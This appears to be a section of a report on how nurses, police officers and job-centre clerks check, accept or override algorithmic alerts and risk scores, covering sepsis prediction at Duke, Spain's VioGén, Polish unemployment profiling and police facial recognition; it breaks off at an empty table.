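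Duke made some of the nurses' habits official. Reading the record was a standard step in the workflow by the time Sandhu and colleagues described it. The nurses had also been keeping a paper form alongside the tablet to make up for what the app could not do. An update in early 2019 let them write longer comments and showed which treatments a doctor had ordered but the patient had not yet received. After the interviews, the team gave the nurses a little authority to let an alert go by dropping the requirement to call about patients for whom a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

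### Whether patients did better

Between March and August 2018, before the launch, 51 percent of patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department received antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test within three hours, and about 9 percent died in hospital. One of the pilot's leaders writes in Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™* that compliance with the three-hour steps was twice as high during the pilot as in the previous two years. According to the institute's annual report, *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025), compliance with the federal treatment steps has risen by 89 percent since 2018, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths has fallen by 27 percent.

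These are large improvements, but the institute built the system, and without a comparison group its figures cannot show how much of the change the system caused. The trial registration, as reproduced by Veeva, lists 32,003 patients in a single arm. The team had considered randomising but worried, among other things, that the small group of trained nurses would carry their new habits to the comparison patients. Meanwhile, the federal sepsis measure was moving towards public reporting, which gave hospitals another reason to improve, and Duke's staff were receiving weekly reports on their performance.

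It is also unclear whether the model itself produced the benefit. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls helped by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds, whatever the app displayed. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about waiting for the phone to ring and imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses upstairs looking down. If that vigilance mattered most, a nurse calling about patients picked by a much cruder score might have achieved a good part of the benefit. The single-arm trial could not separate the model's effect from that of the calls.

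The model itself has since done well elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it ranked the first as higher risk 91 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the site. According to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, few sepsis models perform so well across health systems, and a widely used model from the records company Epic did poorly when outsiders tested it.

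Average precision in the Summa study was less encouraging, at between 0.18 and 0.25. This is roughly the share of flagged patients who really have sepsis, averaged over possible thresholds. Sepsis is rare among emergency patients, so even a model that ranks them very well will produce several false alarms for each correct one, much as at Duke, and someone still has to sort them. The study tested the model on visits from 2020 and 2021, with no nurses making calls, so it shows that the ranking works well in a new setting but not whether the rest of the arrangement would.

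### The role after the pilot

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in 2019, with a workflow adapted to each. According to the project's leader, quoted in Duke Health's *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*, rapid response staff there confer with the physician at the bedside about whether to dismiss an alert, watch the patient or start treatment. A second version went live at one of the hospitals, Duke Regional, in June 2024 and sent 614 pages about 436 patient visits in its first 60 days.

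A newer Duke system provides the best evidence that the nurses' role has lasted. Every 20 minutes, it predicts whether patients on wards just below intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours, and it pages a nurse if the risk is too high. An April 2026 update from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes how the three hospitals handle these pages. At Duke University Hospital, they go to the charge nurse of a patient response team, who receives about nine a day. At Duke Raleigh, a nurse on a dedicated rounding team reads the record, goes to the bedside, calls for help if the patient is getting worse, and writes a note. Duke Regional, which was still preparing to launch, planned to choose its thresholds partly by how many pages its nurses could handle.

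Nurses are now instructed to read the record before acting on an alert, a habit nurses improvised in 2018. They also visit the patient, which the Sepsis Watch nurses did not do. At the nurses' suggestion, the developers lengthened the pause after each page from four hours to six and stopped sending pages about patients on comfort care. Duke has not yet published results on whether the newer system prevents deaths or transfers to intensive care.

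The team estimated that building and launching Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of the many students who helped. Duke also created a full-time post to work with frontline staff. A hospital that licenses the same software and sends its alerts straight to the ward would lack this support.

### Nurses who could see the patient

In 2023 the bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health began using the BioButton, a small sensor that sticks to a patient's chest and continuously records heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital called it "transformational". Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who drew blood for a sepsis alert she doubted, found its alerts vague. She told Hilke Schellmann, for the February 2026 Scientific American article, that they indicated a change in a patient's vital signs but gave no specifics. Following them up often produced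 nothing useful, and they competed with her own sense of which patients needed watching.

Beebe's strongest objection was that the BioButton doesn't record the early signs of bleeding in the brain, a particular danger for these patients. The early signs of such a stroke are things like slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking. Managers had told the nurses that the sensor could help detect this bleeding, but by the time the bleeding affects heart rate and breathing, Beebe said, the patient may be close to death. A nurse who talks to the patient every few hours has a much better chance of noticing in time.

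UC Davis dropped the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says the hospital found that nurses noticed trouble much faster than the device did in the patients who were really sick. The hospital says it ran the sensors alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting the sensors because their alerts offered no clear advantage. The two accounts are compatible, though neither includes figures. The hospital also deserves some credit for keeping its existing monitors in place, which let it compare the two systems and meant that patients' safety did not depend on nurses' judgment alone during the comparison.

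Other hospitals send the alerts to a monitoring team before they reach ward nurses. At Houston Methodist, according to Fortune (2024), nurses monitor BioButton readings around the clock from a control room or from home. This resembles Duke's arrangement, but it helps ward nurses only if the monitoring team holds back most of the false alarms. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Schellmann that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required staff to check each one in person, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously, monitors them continuously and leaves decisions to the care teams.

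Mitchell estimated that half of the alerts at Modesto were false and said colleagues had trouble trusting them. At Duke, four in five high-risk alerts were false, yet the response nurses spoke well of the model's accuracy. The systems may count errors differently, but I think the difference in trust more likely comes from how much work a false alarm caused. At Duke it meant a look at the record and a phone call, while at Modesto it meant a trip to a bedside during a busy shift.

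### Who could refuse, and who answers for the error

Neither Beebe nor Mitchell could turn off an alert. Beebe, a union representative, had used the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the BioButton arrived, but she says managers had few clear answers to the nurses' questions. The decision to keep or drop the device was the hospital's.

Authority over treatment was divided when Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient. The protocol called for fluids in response to the alert, and the charge nurse told Hart to give them. Hart could refuse, but a colleague might still have given them. Only a physician could order a different treatment, and the argument ended when one did. The hospital told Schellmann that it could not discuss the case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. That may well be its policy, but Hart still had to defy a supervisor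 to act on his own judgment.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, makes the broader complaint that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools and give them no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. AI Now is a research institute that is openly critical of the AI industry, and the report describes "AI" as a marketing term and the spread of these tools through hospitals as haphazard and seemingly covert. It draws on focus groups with nurses and opens with a fictional nurse's night shift, a composite of real experiences. For the claim about responsibility, Wells and Park cite a nurses' union survey and Schellmann's article, so it is not new evidence, but it does fit what Hart and Beebe describe.

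On paper, Duke had settled who decides, since the physician made every diagnosis. But the physicians' fear of lawsuits suggests that this did not settle who would be blamed. Each alert leaves a record that the doctor was warned, so a doctor may have to explain ignoring one even after being right to ignore the previous nineteen.

### Why nurses say they would override

Stories like Hart's come from nurses confident enough to tell them. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a more ordinary group of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025, 88 percent of those approached. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk, reordered task lists and suggested text for records. The nurses rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or change the software's recommendation in eight scenarios,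 which gave a score from 8 to 40. They also answered questions about alert fatigue, workload, sleep, resilience, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it) and psychological safety (believing that one can question a team decision without suffering for it).

Alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override. Nurses with low alert fatigue scored an average of 9.4 for this intention, while those with high fatigue scored 18.9, still below the middle of the scale. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link. Age, sex and education made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for working conditions. This agrees with the finding from public administration that coping depends more on the organisation than on the person.

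In the survey, nurses who felt safer in their teams were less inclined to override an alert by dismissing or changing its recommendation. A nurse who can tell a colleague "this looks wrong to me" may have less need to dismiss the recommendation alone.

The researchers sorted the nurses into three groups: over-trusting (27 percent), balanced (41 percent) and resistant (32 percent). The data don't fully support these labels. The researchers sorted the nurses only by measures of strain and support, then named the groups by comparing their attitudes to AI. The "over-trusting" nurses had the least fatigue and distress, but nothing in the survey shows that they trusted the software more than it deserved. The survey also couldn't show whether any override would have been correct. It measured intentions once, in one hospital where only a fifth of the nurses had received formal training on the tools,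 and the researchers had no logs of what anyone did. The finding about fatigue is still worth taking seriously, because a nurse who overrides alerts out of exhaustion will set aside correct ones too.

### When the alert is right

The catheter in Hart's case was plainly visible, but a predictive alert is most useful when there is nothing to see yet, which is also when a bedside check is most likely to reject it. One of the Duke nurses complained that physicians declined to treat patients because their vital signs were stable, when the purpose was to act before they became unstable. Reading the record improved the nurses' calls, but some nurses were also uneasy about calling with so little information and waited for more results to appear, which used up part of the early warning.

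Delay matters because some of these systems probably save lives. Doctors and nurses at five Johns Hopkins sites used a program called TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters, including over 17,000 with sepsis. Scientific American reports that the results suggest earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths, although the research team included Suchi Saria, who founded the company behind the program. At another hospital system, nurses received sepsis alerts and decided which to pass on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* found that they passed on about 55 percent, and that these patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The nurses presumably chose the patients who looked sickest, so passing on the alerts may not explain all of the difference. Each time nurses held back an alert, they risked missing a real case of sepsis, and they may never find out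 if they did.

An alert like the one that put Hart in the wrong with his supervisor could also help a nurse on another ward persuade a senior doctor to come. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, interviewed 22 nurses and senior doctors at three English hospital trusts and watched some of them at work. Junior staff said that an alert gave them the confidence to look further and call a senior colleague. Senior staff relied on alerts less, and one emergency consultant would go back to the patient's chart to see which readings had triggered the alert. Staff made better use of alerts where an emergency outreach team was available day and night.

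### What would show if the nurses stopped

At Duke, the response nurses mainly dealt with false alarms and correct warnings that busy physicians would otherwise have missed. Bedside nurses caught alerts that were not useful and, in Hart's case, a standard treatment that did not suit the patient. All bedside nurses assess patients as part of their job, but they often lack the authority to set an alert aside, or at least believe they do. At Duke, making the calls was an assigned duty from the first day, and reading the charts later became one.

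The Duke role also passes easily from one person to another. At the end of a 12-hour shift, the nurse hands the tablet to whoever is on duty next. One nurse thought any colleague with a good background in general medicine could do the work, though another advised against forcing it on people who did not want it. A nurse's tact and knowledge of particular doctors are harder to pass on.

If the Duke nurses had stopped calling, the hospital would have found out within a week or so, because a patient's card could leave the first screen of the app only after a nurse spoke with the physician, and a committee received weekly figures on how long cards stayed there. Duke Raleigh now compares the number of pages with the number of notes that nurses write. These figures would be much less useful for detecting a nurse who kept calling but no longer read the record first. Her cards would move along as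 before, and only the physicians she called might notice that her calls had become less useful.

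## Scores that staff could change but rarely did: Spanish police and Polish job centres

Melissa Beebe believed that she needed a physician's approval to override an alert. Spanish police officers and Polish job-centre clerks were allowed to replace the computer's classification with their own, but they rarely did. A 2014 study found that Spanish officers kept the computer's risk level in 95 percent of cases, and in the first months of the Polish system clerks kept its result in more than 99 percent. So few changes may mean that the human check was not working, as critics have concluded, but they could also mean that the scores were nearly always correct.

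### A risk level for each woman who reports violence

In Madrid in 2022, Lobna Hemid told the police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions on matters such as weapon use, economic problems and controlling behaviour, and a program called VioGén rated her risk as low. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the police accepted the rating, that she went home with no further protection, and that her husband later killed her.

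Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025 the police had used it for more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million assessments, according to an instruction from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's security department. That is more than eight assessments per woman, because officers reassess the risk as a case develops.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes VioGén as an actuarial system, which gives each answer a fixed weight and combines the answers statistically. The result estimates whether the man will attack again, not how serious the past violence was. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the heaviest weights go to the answers that earlier studies linked most closely to repeat violence. The psychologist in charge of the system declined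 to disclose the exact formula.

Until 2025 there were five levels: "no apreciado" (no appreciable risk), low, medium, high and extreme. Spain's Ministry of Equality says each level came with set police measures. For the lowest scores, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, while a woman at the highest level receives an alarm button. So if an officer leaves a wrong level in place, the woman will usually get the wrong protection.

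### Where the 95 percent comes from

AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise the level when they see a higher risk. This power therefore mainly guards against scores that are too low, the kind of error that call screeners in Allegheny County were best at correcting. Eticas, which audits algorithms, made the 95 percent figure central to its argument that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency onto the system".

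Eticas took the figure from the 2014 study. The ministry revised its protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so the figure may not describe how officers work now. In one passage of the audit, Eticas also writes that 95 percent of officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. Officers could leave 95 percent of assessments unchanged even if nearly every officer had changed a few.

Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén, but the ministry never accepted. Without access to the system's code or data, Eticas then worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of the audit, Eticas reports that 80 percent of the women it interviewed had problems with VioGén, and that only 35 percent of women knew their risk score. Women in touch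 with a support group may have had worse experiences than most, but the finding about scores still matters because a woman who does not know her score cannot tell an officer that it is too low.

The interior ministry replied that VioGén is based on the study of 600,000 real cases, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. That is a reasonable defence of the weights, but it does not address whether officers would notice when the weights produced a bad result for a particular woman. Eticas also points out that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it, or from people with ties to the ministry or the police.

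Hemid's death shows that a missed error can be fatal. She had told the police about repeated beatings, and an officer could reasonably have questioned a low score for that reason alone. But we can't infer from her case how often officers miss such errors. Any method of rating risk will give a low rating to some women whose partners go on to kill them, since killings are rare and hard to predict. Successful overrides are also harder to see than failures. If an officer raises the level and the extra protection keeps the man away, the file shows a woman rated high risk who came to no harm, and the officer may look overcautious.

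### The 2025 version

Police began using a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. A new protocol for assessing and managing risk took effect at the end of June 2025. CCOO, a Spanish trade union confederation, notes that the protocol abolishes the "no apreciado" level, leaving four risk levels. Every woman with an active case should now get at least the measures for low risk. This change alone would not have helped Hemid, whom VioGén had already rated low risk.

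Other changes might have helped her more. The protocol sets out special procedures for men who attack several women or the same woman repeatedly, and for cases where the police have serious difficulty protecting the victim. The system is also meant to alert the judge and the prosecutor to cases that could turn lethal, so people outside the police station may now look at a case even if the officer accepts the score.

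El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3 percent more than the year before. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the system as their workload grows. If so, the new protocol may have come just as officers had less time to disagree with it.

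### Three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". It took eight facts from the centre's database, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk, officially a "client counsellor", then interviewed the person and entered answers to 16 more questions. The program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. It treated a high total as a sign that the person was far from the labour market or not ready to work.

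The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. The shares below come from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin.

| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Mainly job placement, with other help in justified cases | 2% |
| II | Average | The widest range, including training and subsidised work | 65% |
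| III | Lowest | A few optional programmes, which job centres seldom ran | 33% |

In practice, people assigned to profile III often received no help. Poland's state audit office later concluded that the lack of support had helped keep them unemployed.

It is hard to say what a correct profile would have been. Ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula to put a preset share of people in each profile, at first 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in each of the other two. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), found that nobody had properly tested whether the questionnaire measured employment potential. A Polish clerk who doubted a profile had nothing comparable to the blood test a nurse can order to check a sepsis alert.

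### Why clerks left the profile alone

According to the labour ministry, clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases in the early months. This confirms the figure of below 1 percent associated with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Corrections later became more common but stayed below 4 percent. Even in the early months, about half of the clerks had changed a profile at least once, although in nearly a third of job centres nobody had.

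Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that clerks had to type a justification only if they changed the profile, and that the ministry could inspect what they wrote. The program also displayed a warning that it registered every change.

Clerks also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each client counsellor. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to answer on the form. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. At that speed, a clerk would have struggled to learn enough about a person to disagree with the result.

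Some clerks had another reason to accept a profile III score. One said that people in profile III came in only for short, occasional visits, which left more time for those she could help. Lipsky and Tummers describe this kind of rationing, and here the score provided an official reason for it. Many clerks believed that people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance, so they may not have felt they were abandoning anyone.

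The ministry defined the power narrowly, telling clerks in its handbook that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. Officials worried that unemployed people would lie to get a better profile, so the handbook encouraged clerks to suspect the person being interviewed more than the formula.

Blind trust in the computer explains little of why Polish job-centre staff rarely changed its scores. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of staff called the tool useless in their daily work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to correct it. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy,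 organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research focused on people's psychological tendency to over-rely on machines.

### Changing the answers instead

An override count includes only the changes staff make after the score appears. Polish clerks also had discretion earlier, because they turned a conversation into ticks on a form, and a different tick could lead to a different profile. The ministry advised them not to show people the list of possible answers.

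One question was about what made it difficult for the person to find work. Its list of more than 20 fixed answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Some clerks told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they picked the nearest answer, so a homeless man whom employers rejected for having no address might be recorded as facing "too much competition". Others asked about related problems, such as poor health, until they found one on the list. Some decided that a homeless person belonged in profile III and made sure he was placed there, whatever the score.

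These workarounds were common. In a 2019 survey of clerks from 190 job centres, reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, 61 percent said that in at least half of their interviews they met a situation the list of answers did not cover, and 82 percent reworded the questions at least half the time. According to GISWatch, staff sometimes adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

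The override figures therefore understate clerks' influence, and they do not show whether clerks used it well. A clerk could use the form to get a single mother into training, or to send a homeless man to a profile that offered almost no help. The form recorded only the ticked answer, not what the person had said, so nobody could later tell the helpful adjustments from the harmful ones.

Spanish officers can also influence the score through the answers they record. When a woman says her husband reads her messages, one officer may record controlling behaviour and another may not. An officer who fears for her could also answer "yes" wherever there is doubt and get a higher risk level without overriding the score. The 95 percent figure would count all of these as acceptances of the score, so it cannot show how often they happen.

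### The same override rate from a good check and a bad one

In this invented example, two police forces each assess 1,000 women, and officers in each force change the computer's risk level in 50 cases. Both forces therefore keep the computer's level 95 percent of the time.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong levels from the computer | 50 | 200 |
| Levels that officers change | 50 | 50 |
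| Changes that correct a wrong level | 45 | 20 |
| Changes that spoil a right level | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong levels after the check | 10 | 210 |

Officers in force A catch nine out of ten errors. Those in force B catch one in ten and introduce more errors than they remove, so the women there would have been slightly better off if officers had left the levels unchanged. The override rate alone doesn't show this difference because it is the same in both forces.

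The rate is still useful because officers cannot correct more errors than the number of levels they change. At a rate of 5 percent, the Spanish officers could be catching every error only if the computer is wrong in at most one case in 20, which is possible. Clerks in the early months of the Polish system could have caught every error only if the profile was wrong in at most about one case in 170, which is very hard to believe of an untested questionnaire that they completed in five minutes. Either the clerks let many wrong profiles stand, or they had already prevented them by choosing the answers.

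The 2019 survey gives some support to both explanations. Of the clerks surveyed, 18 percent said they always changed a profile that seemed wrong, 40 percent said they mostly did, and 33 percent said they never changed it or mostly left it alone. The first two groups seem too large to fit a correction rate below 4 percent, unless clerks seldom thought a profile was wrong by the time it appeared. Clerks may also have overestimated how often they made changes. The 44 percent who called the tool useless do not show which explanation is right, since a clerk could agree that someone belonged in profile III and still find the label useless because there was nothing to offer that person.

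In Poland, lack of time and the burden of justifying a change are well documented, and the least likely explanation for staff rarely changing scores is that the scores were usually right. I think the Spanish evidence is too thin to show whether officers rarely made changes because the scores were good, or because they were overworked, deferred to the program or feared blame. Fear of blame could push officers either way, because an officer who raises a level takes personal responsibility for a decision that would otherwise rest partly with the program, while one who accepts a low level may be blamed for a death.

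To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where the score is known to be wrong. They can create such cases in experiments, and the software fault in Allegheny County created some by accident. The override counts from Spain and Poland include none. In Spain, later violence is also an unreliable guide to whether the risk level was right, because effective protection prevents the violence that would have justified a high level.

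Contrary to the critics, the Polish ministry, while adjusting the algorithm, took the small number of corrections as a sign that the profiles were right. One report noted that the profiles had met no mass opposition from job-centre staff. But the ministry's own documents also show that it knew clerks were avoiding corrections. It later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage clerks to make them. This was sensible, but it was also an admission that clerks had not made so few corrections because they agreed with the profiles.

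### How Polish profiling ended

Poland stopped profiling unemployed people in 2019 after a legal challenge, not because clerks had corrected the algorithm's decisions. Panoptykon asked for the algorithm in 2015, the ministry refused, and in April 2016 an administrative court ruled in the foundation's favour. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the law on profiling to the Constitutional Tribunal, which found it unconstitutional in 2018 because the government had listed the personal data it would use in a ministerial regulation, when the constitution required an act of parliament. The ruling concerned how the state had authorised its use of data, so it would have applied equally to an accurate algorithm with diligent clerks.

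### Authority without time

Police in Spain mainly need to catch risk levels that are too low for the danger a woman is in. In Poland, job centre staff needed to catch profiles that shut people out of help they could have used.

Checking the score was part of the job in both countries. The officer or clerk who completed the questionnaire had the authority to change the result, and the Polish software kept a record. But staff also need time to check, which Polish clerks clearly lacked and Spanish officers may lack too. The Polish record even discouraged checking, because it drew attention to clerks who disagreed with a profile, while those who accepted a bad one faced no questions.

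Many staff were authorised to check the results. VioGén had more than 31,000 police users by January 2025. In Poland, any client counsellor could change a profile, but about half never did in the early months, so a person's chance of a correction depended on who interviewed them.

The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes a board that meets regularly to evaluate killings, which gives Spain a way to notice the worst failures. A gradual decline in officers' attention would be much harder to see, particularly when many women do not know their score. In Poland, the software logged each override, so the ministry could have seen if overrides stopped altogether. It would have had no such warning if clerks had stopped adjusting the answers. The people they interviewed could not have raised the alarm either, because they had no right of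 appeal and some never learned that they had a profile.

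## Police and camera alerts: facial recognition and a false gun alarm

A Spanish officer who accepts a low risk level may never learn whether it was right. Face matches are easier to check, because an identity card or a fingerprint will usually confirm who the person is. Even so, one man in St. Louis spent 16 months in jail after a match that he said was wrong. Whether anyone catches such an error depends on who receives the match, how much time they have, and whether they look for other evidence.

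### Two ways to match a face

In *live facial recognition*, cameras scan people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A match alerts nearby officers, who must decide almost at once whether to stop the person. In a *retrospective* search, an investigator compares a stored image of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a collection such as mug shots. The software used in Detroit returns matches ranked by likelihood, and a human analyst decides whether any match is a potential suspect, according to IPVM's *False Facial Recognition Arrest Of Pregnant Women*. There is usually time to check a match in a retrospective search, because officers don't have to act before the person walks away.

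Facial recognition software scores how similar two faces are, and the *threshold* is the lowest score that triggers an alert. With a lower threshold, the software finds more wanted people but also produces more *false matches*, in which it pairs a face with a photograph of someone else.

London's early facial recognition trials show the trade-off in setting an alert threshold. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) lists the score of each alert in Soho and Romford, where the threshold was 0.55. Police there stopped nine people on false matches, all with scores of 0.60 or less, and eight people on correct matches, six of them with scores of 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine false stops but missed two of the eight correct matches. The numbers are small, and a good threshold is easy to pick once the results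 are known.

Another weakness of a retrospective search is that somebody tops the ranked list even when the culprit's photograph is not in the collection, and that person will tend to look like the culprit.

### What London officers did with early alerts

Fussey and Murray watched the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten test deployments, from June 2018 to February 2019. The human check was designed to have two stages. An officer in a control room, often a van, compared the two images and decided whether the match was credible. If it was, the officer radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who found the person and checked their identity. The human check was formal from the start because British data protection law generally forbids the police to take a significant decision about someone by automated means alone.

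Officers rejected 16 of the 42 facial recognition alerts and tried to act on the other 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

In the first two deployments, at a shopping centre in Stratford, control room staff rejected no alerts. Officers stopped five people, and all five were false matches. Their briefings had told them never to rely on an alert alone, but also that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Staff first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, and rejections became more common as officers gained confidence in their own judgment.

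Officers had very little time to use their judgment. At Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached the team within seconds. In some later cases, control room staff radioed a description while they were still debating the match, and each time officers tried to stop the person. When staff in the van disagreed, the practice became to intervene, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene".

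In Romford, street officers also carried phone-sized devices that showed each alert at the same time as the control room received it, as well as weaker matches below the threshold. The police intended the devices partly as a second check on the control room's decisions. In practice they only added stops, because officers with devices never turned down a match that the control room had accepted but frequently acted on ones it had rejected or was still considering. In the last deployment, these officers made the deciding choice in at least five stops. Two led to the arrest of wanted people and three were mistakes. In one of the mistaken stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old in school uniform and led the child by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged that match not credible.

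A second reviewer reduces mistaken stops only if both reviewers must agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer independently accepts 30 percent of false matches. Then 9 percent of false matches lead to a stop if both must agree, compared with 51 percent if either can start a stop alone. Romford had two reviewers, but either could start a stop alone.

But the officers who hesitated were not always right. In Soho, one officer concluded that a match was wrong because of an age difference between the images. A colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who turned out to be wanted.

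### London in 2026

The Metropolitan Police now use a threshold of at least 0.6, typically 0.64, although scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable. The force says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that it has made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024. It also says that more than three million faces passed the cameras last year, producing 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. According to deployment records reported by the South East Londoner, 87.5 percent of alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56 percent in 2025.

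Better matching probably explains more of this improvement than better judgment by officers. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025 and that four of them were not stopped. Officers therefore seem to have caught fewer than half of the errors before approaching anyone. They found the rest by talking to the people flagged, which does catch errors but requires stopping innocent people.

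The improved accuracy also makes the officer's task harder in one respect. In the trials most alerts were wrong, so officers had good reason to check each one. If only about one alert in 180 is false, an officer can go months without seeing a false one, which makes automation bias more likely. Far fewer people are stopped by mistake, but the officers who stop them may be more confident in the system.

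In February 2024, near London Bridge, a facial recognition alert matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Comparing the two faces again would probably not have revealed the mistake, but Thompson's identity documents should have. According to the South East Londoner, he showed officers several. They still held him for 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Because he was not arrested, the stop would not appear in a count of wrongful arrests.

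Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The High Court had to decide whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, according to the press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges held that it did not, because it limits deployments to three kinds of situation, sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. These constraints all apply before the cameras go on. The case did not depend on how officers treat an alert, and the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. Page writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Both claimants told LBC they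 would try to challenge the ruling.

Parliament may answer some of those questions. The Home Office announced in November that it would introduce a specific law, a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). For now, each chief officer decides when and how their force uses AI, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

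Big Brother Watch (2025) calls the scanning of three million people mass surveillance, and better handling of alerts by officers would not answer that objection. The group also disputes that the cameras mainly find serious criminals. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, sets out an "alternative story" to the force's own report, based on her tracking of deployments as a Green member of the London Assembly. Critics also point out that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force replies that independent tests found the system balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds it uses. Ten cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly without knowing the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras.

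The next change will move reviewers farther from the street. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, police mounted cameras on street furniture such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers on the ground to identify people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed these cameras, police made 173 arrests, and the force planned to bring the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year. A remote reviewer may be able to think more calmly than one in a van surrounded by a crowd. But remote review depends on good communication with officers on the street, and radios and tablets repeatedly failed in the 2018–19 trials.

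### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American detectives who run retrospective searches have time to check a match, which London's officers lacked, but many have not used it. A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 found that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people on the strength of a match without independent evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known, seven of which were of Black people. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of these cases and to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

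These steps are ordinary detective work and require no knowledge of AI. Officers seem to have believed that the match let them skip this work, and some wrote of a "100% match".

Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis shows where the checks were and how they failed. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* describes the later stages.

| Step | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
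|---|---|---|
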